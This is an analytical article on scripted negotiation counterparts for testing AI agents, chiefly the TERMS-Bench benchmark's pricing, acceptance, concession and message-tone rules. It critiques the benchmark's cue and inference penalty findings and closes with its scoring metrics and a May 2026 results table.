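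An alternative is to accept anything above a threshold that falls over time. One of the freight negotiators that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested does this:

threshold = floor + (target − floor) · (1 − *t*/*T*)^γ, with γ above 1

The paper describes the threshold as falling slowly at first and quickly near the end, but its formula makes the threshold fall quickly at first and slowly near the end. With a floor of 400, a target of 600 and γ = 2, the threshold has dropped to 450 by half-time, three-quarters of the way to the floor. Script designers can catch this kind of mismatch by printing a table of prices before they rely on a formula's description.

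### Reading a script backwards

A seller without any randomness has a more serious problem as a test, because its first few prices can reveal its limit. Under the clock rule with β = 0.5 and ten rounds, the seller asks 600, then 598, then 592, so it has conceded 2 dollars after one round and 8 after two. Doubling the time multiplies the total concession by 2^(1/β), which here is 4, so 1/β must be 2. By the deadline the seller will have conceded 2 · 10², or 200 dollars, so its limit is 400. A buyer who recognises the formula and knows the deadline can work this out while the seller is still asking 592. Rounding prices to whole dollars gives some protection, especially for very stubborn sellers, whose first concessions are fractions of a cent.

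Imitators give themselves away too. Sierra and colleagues suggest making a few random offers at the start and watching whether the replies track them.

Competition made this kind of inference about opponents routine. The yearly contest for negotiating programs, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), runs on GENIUS, a shared Java platform. An organiser defines the issues and gives each side a private scoring function, and GENIUS runs the submitted programs against one another. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program that came second in 2022, 0.001 points behind the winner. After each negotiation, the program splits the opponent's bids into an earlier and a later half and checks whether the later half contains more distinct bids. If so, it splits that half again, and so on. It uses the number of splits to estimate how late the opponent started conceding, and in their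 next negotiation it waits about as long before conceding itself.

ChargingBoul follows a Boulware curve with β = 0.1, so its target, on a scale from 0 to 1, is still 0.83 when a tenth of the time remains. Shymanski had it draw each bid at random from a band around that target, partly to make the strategy harder to detect. Modelling the opponent isn't always necessary, since MiCRO, which doesn't do it, outperformed the strongest entries from four years of the contest.

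A test counterpart's rules need to be hard for the agent to infer but fully known to the evaluator. Random draws from known distributions meet both needs, because the agent sees only one noisy price while the evaluator knows the probability of every price the counterpart could have named.

### TERMS-Bench: the first price

TERMS-Bench's counterpart works this way. At the start of each negotiation the program draws its hidden type (reservation price, urgency and stance). For a seller, the first ask is then:

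first ask = limit + *d* · *m* · (highest allowed price − limit) + noise

*m* = 1 − 0.30 · urgency, plus 0.15 if aggressive, minus 0.15 if conciliatory

The harshness *d* is a random number between 0.20 and 0.80 that the agent never sees. The noise has a standard deviation of 2% of the public price range. If the result is below the seller's limit or above the highest allowed price, the program moves it to the nearest permitted price. A buyer counterpart mirrors this formula and all the rules below.

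If prices may run from 0 to 1,000, a seller with a limit of 400 and an urgency of 0.5 opens, before noise, at these prices:

| Stance | Softest opening | Middle | Harshest opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conciliatory | 484 | 610 | 736 |
| Neutral | 502 | 655 | 808 |
| Aggressive | 520 | 700 | 880 |

Zhang and colleagues randomise the harshness, *d*, so that the agent can't calculate the limit from the first price. If *d* were always 0.5, an agent that saw an ask of 655 and knew the seller to be neutral and moderately urgent could calculate that the limit was exactly 400. With *d* anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, the same ask is compatible with any limit from 0 to about 584. The ask still carries some information, because a seller with a limit of 600 would ask so little only through noise.

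When the agent opens, the counterpart first decides whether to accept. If it refuses, it draws its own first price from the same formula, which doesn't include the agent's bid. Bids of 100 and 350 therefore lead to the same distribution of first asks. The agent can't anchor this counterpart, but the counterpart's opening may well influence the agent.

### Whether it accepts

After each later offer, the program makes up to two random draws. The counterpart accepts with probability *a*. If it doesn't accept, it leaves with probability *w*, and otherwise it names a new price:

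accept: *a*

leave: (1 − *a*) · *w*

counter-offer: (1 − *a*) · (1 − *w*)

In the last round there is no time for a counter-offer, so the negotiation ends without a deal.

The acceptance probability comes from a score:

score = 6 · favourability + urgency − 2 · (1 − √(*k*/*K*)) + ρ · speed + ξ · rigidity

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) if the offer is within the counterpart's limit, and 0 otherwise

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance. Favourability is the distance between the offer and the counterpart's limit, divided by the price range, so a better offer raises the chance. The condition on the second line prevents a seller from selling at a loss.

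The third term is the deadline, where *k* is the current round and *K* is the last. It lowers the score by 1.37 in the first of ten rounds, by 0.59 in the fifth and not at all in the tenth. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the square root to spread deadline pressure over the later part of the negotiation instead of concentrating nearly all of it in the final round. The square root does prevent a last-minute jump, but most of the pressure has arrived by the fifth round, when a Boulware seller would barely have conceded.

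The last two terms depend on how the agent has behaved. Speed is its average concession over its last three moves before the current offer, as a fraction of the price range, and is negative if the agent has been backing away. Rigidity is 1 if the latest of those moves was smaller than 10% of the range, and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 until the agent has two earlier offers on record. Their weights depend on the counterpart's stance and on its family. These are the values for the preset that Zhang and colleagues call type-instrumental, which two of the six families use, together with a weight λ₂ for the counter-offer rule:

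| Weight | Conciliatory | Neutral | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ, on speed | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| ξ, on rigidity | +0.40 | 0 | −0.50 |
| λ₂, on recent concessions | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These weights are meant to reward the buyer for working out the seller's stance. A firm buyer does well against a conciliatory seller but badly against an aggressive one, which also exploits a buyer who concedes quickly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that measured concessions work best against the aggressive type.

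That advice is hard to follow with the default numbers. On a range of 1,000, any raise below 100 counts as rigid, and half the benchmark's zones are only about 170 to 320 wide on that scale. Raising a bid by 30 each round is an ordinary way to bargain, but it counts as rigid, just as not moving does. With an aggressive seller, it is slightly worse than not moving, because the speed term deducts a further 0.02. So for most agents, the rigidity term probably acts as a fixed bonus or penalty that starts in the third round.

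### When it leaves

A seller that never leaves would let the agent make absurd offers for free. The chance of leaving is:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* = −4.5 + 30 · shortfall + 1.5 · clock

The shortfall is how far the offer falls outside the counterpart's limit, as a fraction of the price range. The clock runs from 0 in the middle round to 1 in the last. Before the middle round, or whenever the offer is within the limit, *w* is simply 0. With ten rounds, a range of 1,000 and a seller's limit of 400, the chances are:

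| Buyer's bid | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 390 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| 350 | 4.7% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| 250 | 50% | 71% | 82% |

A buyer who stays at 350 throughout has about an even chance of reaching the end without the seller leaving, but the seller will almost certainly leave if the buyer stays at 250.

The grace period before round five gives an agent time to recognise a hopeless negotiation and leave first. The evaluator learns more when the agent leaves than when the seller does. The seller never leaves over an offer it could accept, so an agent can bargain hard inside the zone without driving it away. But the agent doesn't know where the zone begins, so a low bid late in the negotiation risks making the seller leave.

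Urgency and stance have no direct effect on leaving. Zhang and colleagues left them out because both already influence acceptance and concessions, and letting them affect leaving too might have made them dominate the counterpart's behaviour. This differs somewhat from ordinary life, where one would expect an aggressive seller to walk out sooner than a conciliatory one.

### What it asks next

If the seller neither accepts nor leaves, it moves part of the way from its last ask towards its limit:

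λ = 0.12 + 0.28 · urgency − λ₂ · recent concessions, minus 0.10 if aggressive, plus 0.10 if conciliatory

next ask = last ask − λ · (last ask − limit) + noise

"Recent concessions" is the same average as speed, except that it counts any backward move as zero. The program keeps λ between 0 and 1. Unlike the tit-for-tat seller, this seller concedes less when the agent has recently conceded more.

By default, the counterpart concedes slowly. A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 has λ = 0.26 when the buyer doesn't move, so 55% of the original distance to its limit remains after two counter-offers and 41% after three. Zhang and colleagues replaced earlier, faster settings with these because a seller that concedes to its limit quickly leaves little to negotiate.

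The noise helps hide the counterpart's limit, as the random harshness does in the opening. Without it, three prices would be enough to calculate the limit. The neutral seller would go from 600 to 548 and then to 509.52. The second step is 74% as large as the first, so λ is 0.26, and the distance from the opening price to the limit is 52 / 0.26 = 200, which puts the limit at 400. The noise has a standard deviation of 1%, 3% or 8% of the range, depending on the family, and even the smallest setting ruins this calculation. If the second price is 558 and the third is 517, the same arithmetic puts the limit below minus 1,000. A better method would use many rounds and the known odds of each type, but it could only narrow down the limit.

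Noise alone could make the seller raise its price or drop below its limit. A final step, called a projection, prevents this by replacing any price above the last ask with the last ask and any price below the limit with the limit. At the noisiest setting, a neutral seller of that family with a last ask of 600, facing a buyer who concedes 3% of the range per round, repeats 600 about 28% of the time and asks exactly 400, its limit, about 3% of the time. Once it asks 400, it repeats that price from then on. An agent that hears the same price twice can't be sure whether the seller has reached its limit or only repeated a higher ask.

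### One round, worked through

This example applies the rules together in a single round. The price range is 1,000, the seller's limit is 400, its last ask was 600 and its urgency is 0.5. It is round 5 of 10, the round limit that Zhang and colleagues use in their calculations. The buyer has been raising its bid by 30 a round and now bids 450.

The bid is 50 above the limit, so favourability is 0.05 and contributes 0.30 to the score. Urgency adds 0.50 and the deadline subtracts 0.59, which leaves 0.21. The buyer's speed is 0.03 and its rigidity is 1. With the type-instrumental weights, the three stances give:

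| Stance | Score | Chance of accepting 450 | λ | Next ask before noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conciliatory | 0.61 | 65% | 0.351 | 530 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 55% | 0.245 | 551 |
| Aggressive | −0.31 | 42% | 0.130 | 574 |

The seller won't leave, because 450 is within its limit. Nearly all the difference in acceptance comes from rigidity. If the buyer had jumped from 350 to 450 a round earlier and were now repeating 450, the aggressive seller's chance of accepting would be 54%.

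A conciliatory seller with an urgency of 0.12 and an aggressive seller with an urgency of 0.91 would both make a counter-offer of 551 on average, though a buyer might conclude from that offer that the seller is neutral. The two sellers are also about equally likely to accept 450, at 56% and 53% respectively, so a buyer who gets the stance wrong here loses almost nothing.

The price of the bid also matters surprisingly little. For the neutral seller, the chance of acceptance and the buyer's expected gain from this round alone, if the buyer's own limit is 600, are:

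| Bid | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain this round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 399 | 0% | 0 |
| 400 | 48% | 95 |
| 450 | 55% | 83 |
| 500 | 62% | 62 |
| 550 | 69% | 35 |
| 600 | 75% | 0 |

This seller gives up its entire profit nearly half the time, yet it refuses a quarter of the time when the buyer offers its own last asking price. If it refuses 560, it typically asks for about 551 next, so the buyer gains from the refusal. Faratin and colleagues' acceptance test would prevent both behaviors.

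The seller also makes a new random decision after each refusal, so repeating a bid can work. A buyer who bids 410 in every round has a 31% chance of acceptance in round one and 49% in round five, for a 93% chance of a deal over the five rounds. With an aggressive seller, the chance of a deal is still 87%. Finding the seller's limit is the hard part, since a buyer who repeats 390 will never get a deal. The benchmark therefore mostly rewards agents that approach the limit slowly from below, and an agent that opens with a fair price in the middle of the bargaining zone gives away most of its advantage.

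### What the rules leave out

The British Telecom programs could trade faster completion for lower quality, but TERMS-Bench's main version involves negotiating only over price, so it can't test whether an agent would spot a trade that helps both sides.

A deal in round ten is also worth as much as the same deal in round one, even to an impatient counterpart. This makes the patient strategies above look better than they would for a firm that has to pay staff or rent a warehouse while it negotiates. Zhang and colleagues offer an extension that charges an operating cost for every round, but their main ranking doesn't include it.

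None of the formulas above includes the agent's words, so a buyer who mentions a cheaper bicycle down the road, truthfully or not, has the same chance of success as one who doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues say they did not estimate the counterpart's numbers from data on human behaviour. They present the counterpart as an instrument grounded in the literature and reject the label "purely hand-engineered", because earlier research supports each ingredient: first offers affect final prices, concession patterns shape what people believe about each other's limits, and deadlines change how people bargain. They cite the game theorist Sergiu Hart, who argued that when a theory doesn't specify the bargaining procedure, any assumptions about it are bound to be ad hoc.

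This is a good defence of including these ingredients in a tool for finding where an agent goes wrong, but a much weaker defence of their particular values, which can determine which style of bargaining wins. In the worked round, the weight on favourability is 6, and the buyer's best bid is the seller's limit of 400. With a weight of 20, a bid of 450 would succeed 71% of the time and earn 107 on average, against 95 for a bid of 400, so the buyer would do better by leaving the seller some profit. Choosing between 6 and 20 would require data on how often real sellers accept such bids.

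## Messages, tone and families of counterparts

The rules described so far produce only prices and decisions, but the people and firms that AI agents will bargain with also write messages. A scripted counterpart can do the same and still follow its fixed rule, as long as it makes each decision before the message expressing it is written.

### Decide first, speak second

The idea of separating strategy from wording comes from research on building negotiators. Earlier neural networks learned the two together, which made them hard to control, and training them by reward tended to produce degenerate strategies. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses one component to choose a coarse dialogue act, such as propose(price=50), and another to put it into words, such as "The bike is brand new. Selling for just $50!" A designer can then change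 the strategy, by training or with hand-written rules, without changing the component that writes the sentences. In tests with people, these systems succeeded more often than earlier ones and bargained in a more human way.

TERMS-Bench uses the same split for a test counterpart. The simulator first decides whether to accept, leave or make a counter-offer, and at what price. It then draws a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a message of one to three sentences based on these choices. On the TERMS-Bench website, the developers describe the counterpart as a fixed stochastic policy and "not a second language model", which is true of its decisions but not of its messages.

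GPT-5.2 receives the counterpart's role, the round number, the conversation so far and the values the simulator has already fixed. It must repeat the price exactly and may not add numbers, deadlines or factual claims. Its prompt doesn't include the seller's limit, so it can't reveal it. The agent also receives the price in a separate field, and only that price is binding, so a badly worded message can't change the terms of a deal.

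If the call to GPT-5.2 fails or returns nothing usable, the program sends a stock sentence such as "I can offer this at $551." This fallback doesn't help when GPT-5.2 writes a fluent message in the wrong tone. A designer could check for that by asking people to label the tone of a sample of messages and comparing their labels with the tones the simulator drew.

The program stores each message and reuses it whenever the same prompt recurs, so an exact repeat of a negotiation produces the same words. But the prompt includes the agent's messages, so two agents that make identical offers in different words will get differently worded replies. The evaluator can know the probability of each price in advance, but not the wording of the replies.

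### How the simulator draws a tone

The tone depends only on the counterpart's stance. The simulator draws a number from a bell curve centred on +1 for a conciliatory counterpart, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an aggressive one, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The tone is positive if the number is above 0.5, negative if it is below −0.5, and neutral otherwise.

The posture also depends on what is happening in the negotiation. When the counterpart makes an offer, each posture gets a weight:

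concede: bias + 2 · (*c* − 0.10)

hold: bias

press: bias + 2 · (√(*k*/*K*) − 0.80) − *c*

Here *c* is the share the counterpart has just given up of the remaining distance to its limit, and *k* is the current round out of *K*. The biases for conceding, holding and pressing are 1, 0 and −1 for a conciliatory counterpart, 0, 0.5 and 0 for a neutral one, and −1, 0 and 1 for an aggressive one. The probability of each posture is *e* to the power of its weight, divided by the sum of these terms for all three postures. A large concession makes conciliatory language more likely, and an approaching deadline makes pressure more likely.

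Take the conciliatory and the aggressive seller from the previous section's worked round, who both came down from 600 dollars to about 551 in round five of ten. Each gave up 49 of the 200 dollars above its limit, so *c* is 0.245. If their messages are informative, the probabilities, with a neutral seller for comparison, are:

| Stance | Positive / neutral / negative tone | Conceding / holding / pressing posture |
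| --- | --- | --- |
| Conciliatory | 75% / 23% / 2% | 75% / 21% / 5% |
| Neutral | 25% / 50% / 25% | 37% / 45% / 18% |
| Aggressive | 2% / 23% / 75% | 15% / 31% / 54% |

If the simulator draws a positive tone and a conceding posture for the conciliatory seller, GPT-5.2 might write, "Thanks for moving up. I'd like to find a price that suits us both, so I can come down to $551." If it draws a negative tone and a pressing posture for the aggressive seller, GPT-5.2 might write, "That bid is still too low, and this can't drag on. My price is $551, and I need an answer."

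The conciliatory seller is about 160 times as likely as the aggressive one to send a positive, conceding message at this point. If the buyer initially considered all three stances equally likely, this one message would raise the probability of a conciliatory seller to 85%. Some doubt remains because a neutral seller sounds friendly a quarter of the time, but the simulator draws a new tone each round, so a few messages together are strong evidence.

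### The six families

TERMS-Bench varies both the counterpart's reactions and its language. Each of its six counterpart families is a set of values for the same formulas, and the agent doesn't know which family it faces.

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Tone and posture | Price noise, as a share of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | Weaker | Informative | 1% |
| Taciturn | Weaker | Always neutral and holding | 1% |
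| Expressive | Stronger | Informative | 3% |
| Strategic | Stronger | Always neutral and holding | 3% |
| Stochastic | Moderate | Faintly informative | 8% |
| Adversarial | Strongest | Always negative and pressing | 1% |

The first four families form a two-by-two design. Candid and Taciturn sellers choose prices by the same rule, so comparing them should show whether an agent uses what a seller's language reveals. Expressive and Strategic sellers allow the same comparison, but both react more strongly to the agent.

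Comparing Candid with Expressive, or Taciturn with Strategic, is meant to show whether an agent can distinguish a seller's character from its reaction to the agent's own behaviour. If a buyer has been raising its bid by 90 dollars a round on a price range of 1,000, an aggressive Expressive seller with an urgency of 0.5 stops conceding, whereas its Candid equivalent still covers 7% of the remaining distance. The buyer might conclude that the Expressive seller has reached its limit, when the seller would concede again if the buyer raised its bid more slowly.

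The two kinds of seller are hard to distinguish when the buyer makes smaller raises. In the worked round, where the buyer raises by 30 and bids 450, a neutral seller accepts 55% of the time under either setting and otherwise asks for 551 or 553. The difference is larger for an aggressive seller, which accepts 42% of the time with the weaker reactions and 36% with the stronger ones. This half of the design will therefore have little effect on agents that concede in small steps.

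The Stochastic family is supposed to test whether agents read too much into noisy evidence. A conciliatory Stochastic seller sounds positive 60% of the time, and an aggressive one 23%, so a friendly message means much less than it does from a Candid seller. The price noise also makes sellers in this family more generous. The program never lets a seller raise its price, so it cuts off most of the upward noise and keeps most of the downward noise. In the worked round, a neutral Stochastic seller would ask for 552 without noise but asks for about 540 on average with it, and the next round starts from the lower price.

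This probably explains some of the good scores against Stochastic sellers, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that agents cope well with noise. The benchmark includes three simple bots that give up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The 1% and 10% bots did better against Stochastic counterparts than against any other family, although they don't interpret anything.

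The Adversarial family combines hostile language with tougher price rules and a population that is 80% aggressive. Most models scored lowest against this family, but that result alone isn't enough to tell how much the hostile language lowered their scores. The 30% bot scored highest against this family, perhaps because its large steps often avoid the penalty for rigid bargaining.

### Do informative messages make agents worse off?

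Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of informative language by subtracting an agent's average surplus efficiency against Taciturn and Strategic counterparts from its average against Candid and Expressive ones. All 13 models did worse against the Candid and Expressive counterparts, even though an agent with extra information ought to do at least as well. This loss, which they call the cue penalty, was smallest for GPT-5.4, at 0.009. The main text gives the largest as 0.063, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but an appendix table lists 0.072 for GPT-5.5. On the bicycle, with its 200-dollar zone, these losses amount to about 2 to 14 dollars.

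The 95% interval excludes zero for nine of the 13 models, and a test across all 13 gives a p-value of 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes their bargaining brittle.

The bots give a reason to doubt part of this result. They follow a price rule and ignore messages, so they shouldn't have a cue penalty at all. Yet the published scores imply penalties of 0.033 for the 1% bot, 0.039 for the 10% bot and 0.002 for the 30% bot. Zhang and colleagues also break down the scores of ten language models by family, which allows a separate comparison for each pair:

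| Average loss when cues are informative | Candid compared with Taciturn | Expressive compared with Strategic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten language models | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| 1% bot | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| 10% bot | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 30% bot | 0.005 | −0.001 |

Candid and Taciturn counterparts respond to a given bid in the same way, so the bots' losses most likely come from the scenarios. The seeds depend on the family, so Candid counterparts have different stances, urgencies and opening prices from Taciturn ones. If the Candid scenarios happened to be harder, the agents would have lost money there regardless of the messages. The models also lose more in the pair where two of the bots lose more, which is consistent with the scenarios being partly responsible.

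The p-value doesn't rule this out. It is calculated as if the 13 models were independent evidence, but they all played the same scenarios, so an unlucky set of Candid draws would hurt all of them. Subtracting the bots' average loss from the models' average leaves about 0.015, although three crude bots aren't enough to establish the true figure. Zhang and colleagues could test this directly by giving Taciturn counterparts the same draws as Candid ones, so that only the language differs.

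In the version with Amazon prices, the cue penalty shrank for all 11 models tested and disappeared for three. It fell from 0.063 to 0.021 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.072 to 0.004 for GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a public reference price made agents less sensitive to tone. That may be right, but the scenarios also changed, and the median reduction of 0.040 is about as large as the 10% bot's penalty.

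### Turning the messages off

A more direct test is to remove the counterpart's messages. Zhang and colleagues did this for three models in scenarios where a deal was possible, leaving the rules for prices and decisions unchanged. For each model, they compared 600 negotiations with messages to 240 without (230 for Claude).

| Model | With messages | Without messages | Change, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
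| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.670 | 0.706 | +0.036 (−0.001 to +0.070) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.588 | 0.630 | +0.042 (+0.006 to +0.079) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.188 | 0.216 | +0.028 (−0.008 to +0.066) |

All three models earned more without messages, and their ranking stayed the same. The two stronger models closed about as many deals as they did with messages, but at better prices. Claude and Grok gained between 0.045 and 0.075 against Candid and Adversarial counterparts, whose language is the most emotional. The comparison isn't paired, so differences between the two sets of scenarios may account for some of the gain.

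Against Strategic counterparts, Claude did 0.032 worse without messages and GPT-4o-mini did 0.010 worse. Both differences could easily be chance, because the silent condition had only 40 negotiations per family, which puts the margin of error at roughly 0.09. Zhang and colleagues read the differences as evidence that agents can use language when it is the only informative signal. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with their design, in which a Strategic counterpart always has a neutral tone and a holding posture, so its messages contain almost nothing that the price doesn't.

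Another experiment used a better design. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini each played 720 negotiations with messages and 720 without, and the counterparts' hidden types were the same in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues repeated this while telling the agents progressively more about the counterpart. The scores in feasible negotiations were:

| What the agent knows | GPT-5 with / without messages | GPT-4o-mini with / without messages |
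| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 0.522 / 0.558 | 0.210 / 0.201 |
| The formulas | 0.572 / 0.610 | 0.189 / 0.165 |
| The formulas and the family | 0.585 / 0.608 | 0.175 / 0.141 |
| Also urgency and stance | 0.615 / 0.636 | 0.180 / 0.145 |
| Also the limit | 0.967 / 0.967 | 0.176 / 0.182 |

GPT-5 did better without messages, except when it knew the counterpart's limit, in which case messages made no difference. Easier scenarios can't account for this, so it is the paper's best evidence that a capable model can lose money by reading the counterpart's messages. The loss of 0.036 in the first row is about seven dollars on the bicycle.

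GPT-4o-mini mostly did better with messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language partly replaces the structural reasoning that a smaller model can't do. But the same model appeared to do better without messages in the earlier experiment, so its results don't support a firm conclusion.

Both experiments switched GPT-5.2's messages on or off, but neither tried another writer, so some of the effect could come from GPT-5.2's particular style. That style does not obviously favour or hurt OpenAI's own models, since GPT-5.4 had the smallest cue penalty and GPT-5.5 the largest. Still, a benchmark could have several language models write messages with the same tones and prices, then check whether the ranking stays the same. Comparing these messages with stock sentences would also separate the effect of a friendly or hostile tone from the effect of having any message at all.

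### Do agents use what they infer?

The other half of the two-by-two design tests inference. Zhang and colleagues expected knowing a counterpart's type to help more against Candid and Taciturn counterparts, which react less to the agent, than against Expressive and Strategic ones. But 10 of the 13 models scored lower against Candid and Taciturn counterparts. The largest loss, called the inference penalty, was 0.029 for Claude Opus 4.6.

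This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the cue penalty. Every model's interval includes zero. A test that uses the size of the losses gives a p-value of about 0.008, while one that counts only their signs gives 0.046 in the appendix and 0.073 in the main text. Both tests again treat models that shared scenarios as independent.

The differences for the bots, which infer nothing, ranged from a loss of 0.022 to a gain of 0.010, nearly the same range as for the models. The two pairs of families differ in price noise as well as in how they react. An agent might score lower against Candid and Taciturn counterparts because they are harder to beat, even if it inferred their types perfectly. A fairer measure would compare each score with the best score achievable against that family.

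The noise may also explain why, with Amazon prices, the inference penalty appeared in all 11 models and grew in ten of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a wide price range makes inference more important, but noise also grows with the range. The median range there was 1,694 dollars, while the median zone of possible agreement was about 29 dollars wide. Suppose a seller whose last ask was 50 dollars above its limit is about to concede a quarter of that gap. It has about a 1% chance of dropping to its limit with 1% noise, and about a 23% chance with 3% noise. Expressive and Strategic sellers would therefore be far easier to bargain with, whether or not the agent understood them.

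Cosentino and colleagues provide better evidence for the general claim that agents fail to use what they know. They gave agents information about a partner's preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better outcomes from the information. This finding doesn't depend on comparing easier and harder opponents.

TERMS-Bench agents also seem to be poor at the inference itself. Each model gives a probability for each stance, and the ten models with published figures picked the right stance between 39% and 46% of the time. A simple rule would call a friendly counterpart conciliatory, a matter-of-fact one neutral and a hostile one aggressive. Applied to a single message, with no knowledge of the family, this rule would be right about 54% of the time on average. That figure assumes that the agent has a message to read and reads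 its tone correctly, but some negotiations end before the counterpart has said anything useful. Even so, the models apparently had more information than they used.

### Persuasion goes unmeasured

All these tests concern how the agent listens. A negotiator also talks to change the other side's mind, and an evaluation that ignores persuasion may miss an important skill.

Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that an agent's messages "may influence counterpart behavior through the cue layer". But the simulator's rules for tone, posture, prices and acceptance don't use those messages. The messages enter only the prompt for GPT-5.2, so they can change how the counterpart expresses a tone and price that the simulator has already chosen. They can affect the outcome only indirectly, if GPT-5.2's reply leads the agent to act differently.

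In one published negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling and opened at 88, calling this "a fair starting point". It pointed out its concessions as it came down to 79. The buyer accepted that price, which gave Claude about 89% of the zone. Appeals to fairness might well have helped with a human buyer, but the simulated buyer couldn't take them into account.

The best prompt found by an automatic search told the agent to mention comparable prices, budget limits and alternatives. These arguments could not have raised the score, so the search must have kept the advice for some other reason, perhaps because it appeared alongside useful advice about prices.

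An agent's messages can matter a great deal when the other side can respond to them. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had language models negotiate with one another and found that pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively could substantially raise a model's win rate. TERMS-Bench would give no credit for either tactic. A company choosing an agent to negotiate with people should therefore treat the agent's TERMS-Bench score as a measure of pricing and listening.

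One argument for leaving persuasion out of a benchmark is that rewarding it can also reward lying. If feigned desperation wins concessions, the best liar could rank first. An agent gains nothing by deceiving a counterpart that doesn't respond to arguments, but it also gains nothing from honest persuasion, such as pointing out a real fault in the bicycle being sold.

### Letting words count

One remedy is to sort the agent's messages into a few acts, like the coarse acts that He and colleagues used, and make the counterpart's rule depend on them. The acts might include citing an alternative, giving a reason for the price and threatening to leave. Each would add a fixed amount to the score that determines acceptance, and the evaluator would still know every probability once a message was labeled.

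Labelling introduces errors, though. Say that citing a cheaper bicycle adds 0.5 to the neutral seller's score in the worked round, which raises its chance of accepting 450 from 55% to 67%. If the classifier recognises 90% of such messages and wrongly finds one in 10% of the others, the average chances become 66% with the argument and 56% without it. In general:

measured effect = true effect · (detection rate − false alarm rate)

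Here the argument keeps only 80% of its effect. Such errors make persuasion look less useful than it is, but they affect every agent equally as long as the classifier is equally accurate on each agent's writing.

The more serious problem is a classifier that recognises arguments more reliably in some agents' messages than in others'. If it recognises the argument in 95% of one agent's messages and 70% of another's, the first agent's bids will succeed about three percentage points more often for the same argument. The counterpart would still apply one rule to every text, but the ranking would partly reflect how well each agent's style suited the classifier, and running more negotiations wouldn't remove the bias. A designer would have to label a sample of each agent's messages by hand and publish the classifier's error rates for each agent. The counterpart should also count each argument only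 once, or agents could profit by repeating a phrase that the classifier recognises.

Alternatively, the agent could choose an act from a menu and submit it alongside its price and message. TERMS-Bench already uses structured replies, so this would be easy to add, and it would avoid classification errors. It would test whether an agent knows which argument to use, but not whether it can express that argument convincingly. An agent could also select "cites an alternative" without mentioning one in its message.

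In either case the designer has to decide how much each argument is worth, and without data on how real buyers and sellers respond, the benchmark would reward agents for matching the designer's guess. Evidence that the counterpart can check would reduce this problem. For example, the buyer might receive a genuine quote of $430 from another shop and choose when to show it. A seller with a limit of $400 would have a clear reason to go below $430, and a buyer without a quote would gain nothing by inventing one. TERMS-Bench would first have to give agents real alternatives, because walking away is currently worth zero to both sides.

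## Scoring against a counterpart whose rules are known

An agent that pays 520 dollars for the bicycle may have misread the seller, or read the seller correctly and then bargained badly. An evaluator can't tell which from the price alone. An evaluator who knows the seller's rules can compare the agent's guesses with the seller's real limit, and can calculate what an expert player would have earned in the same position.

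### The scores

Suppose an agent plays the buyer in seven negotiations and should pay no more than 600. In five of them the seller will accept 400 or more. The agent buys at 450, 480, 500 and 520 in four of these and reaches no deal in the fifth. In the other two negotiations the seller needs at least 650, so no price suits both sides. The agent walks away from one and buys at 660 in the other.

The agent's surplus efficiency in the five feasible negotiations is 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0, which averages 0.45. Zhang and colleagues split this score into two factors:

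surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share of the zone in completed deals

0.45 = 0.80 × 0.5625

An agent that closed every deal at a share of 0.45 would score the same, but its developer would have a different problem to fix.

The false agreement rate is the share of no-deal negotiations that end in a deal, here one in two. The purchase at 660 is also a critical violation, because it loses the agent money. Offering such a price is a violation even if the seller refuses. An agent also commits a violation if it names a price outside the public range or takes an action the protocol forbids, such as accepting before the other side has made an offer. This agent committed a violation in one negotiation out of seven, or 14%.

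Agents can also report what they believe about the counterpart's hidden type, and the evaluator averages three errors:

belief error = (limit error + urgency error + stance error) / 3

The limit error is the distance between the guess and the truth, divided by the price range. With a range of 1,000, guessing 450 for a limit of 400 gives an error of 0.05. Guessing an urgency of 0.7 when it is 0.5 gives an error of 0.20. For stance, the agent reports three probabilities, and the error is half the sum of their squared distances from the truth, known as a Brier score. If the agent says 50% conciliatory, 30% neutral and 20% aggressive, and the seller is neutral, the stance error is ½(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2²) = 0.39. The belief error is the average of the three errors, 0.21.

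### Results from May 2026

| Agent | Surplus efficiency | Agreement rate | Share of zone per deal | Belief error | Critical violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.222 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.229 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.271 | 0 |
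| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.228 | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.228 | 0 |
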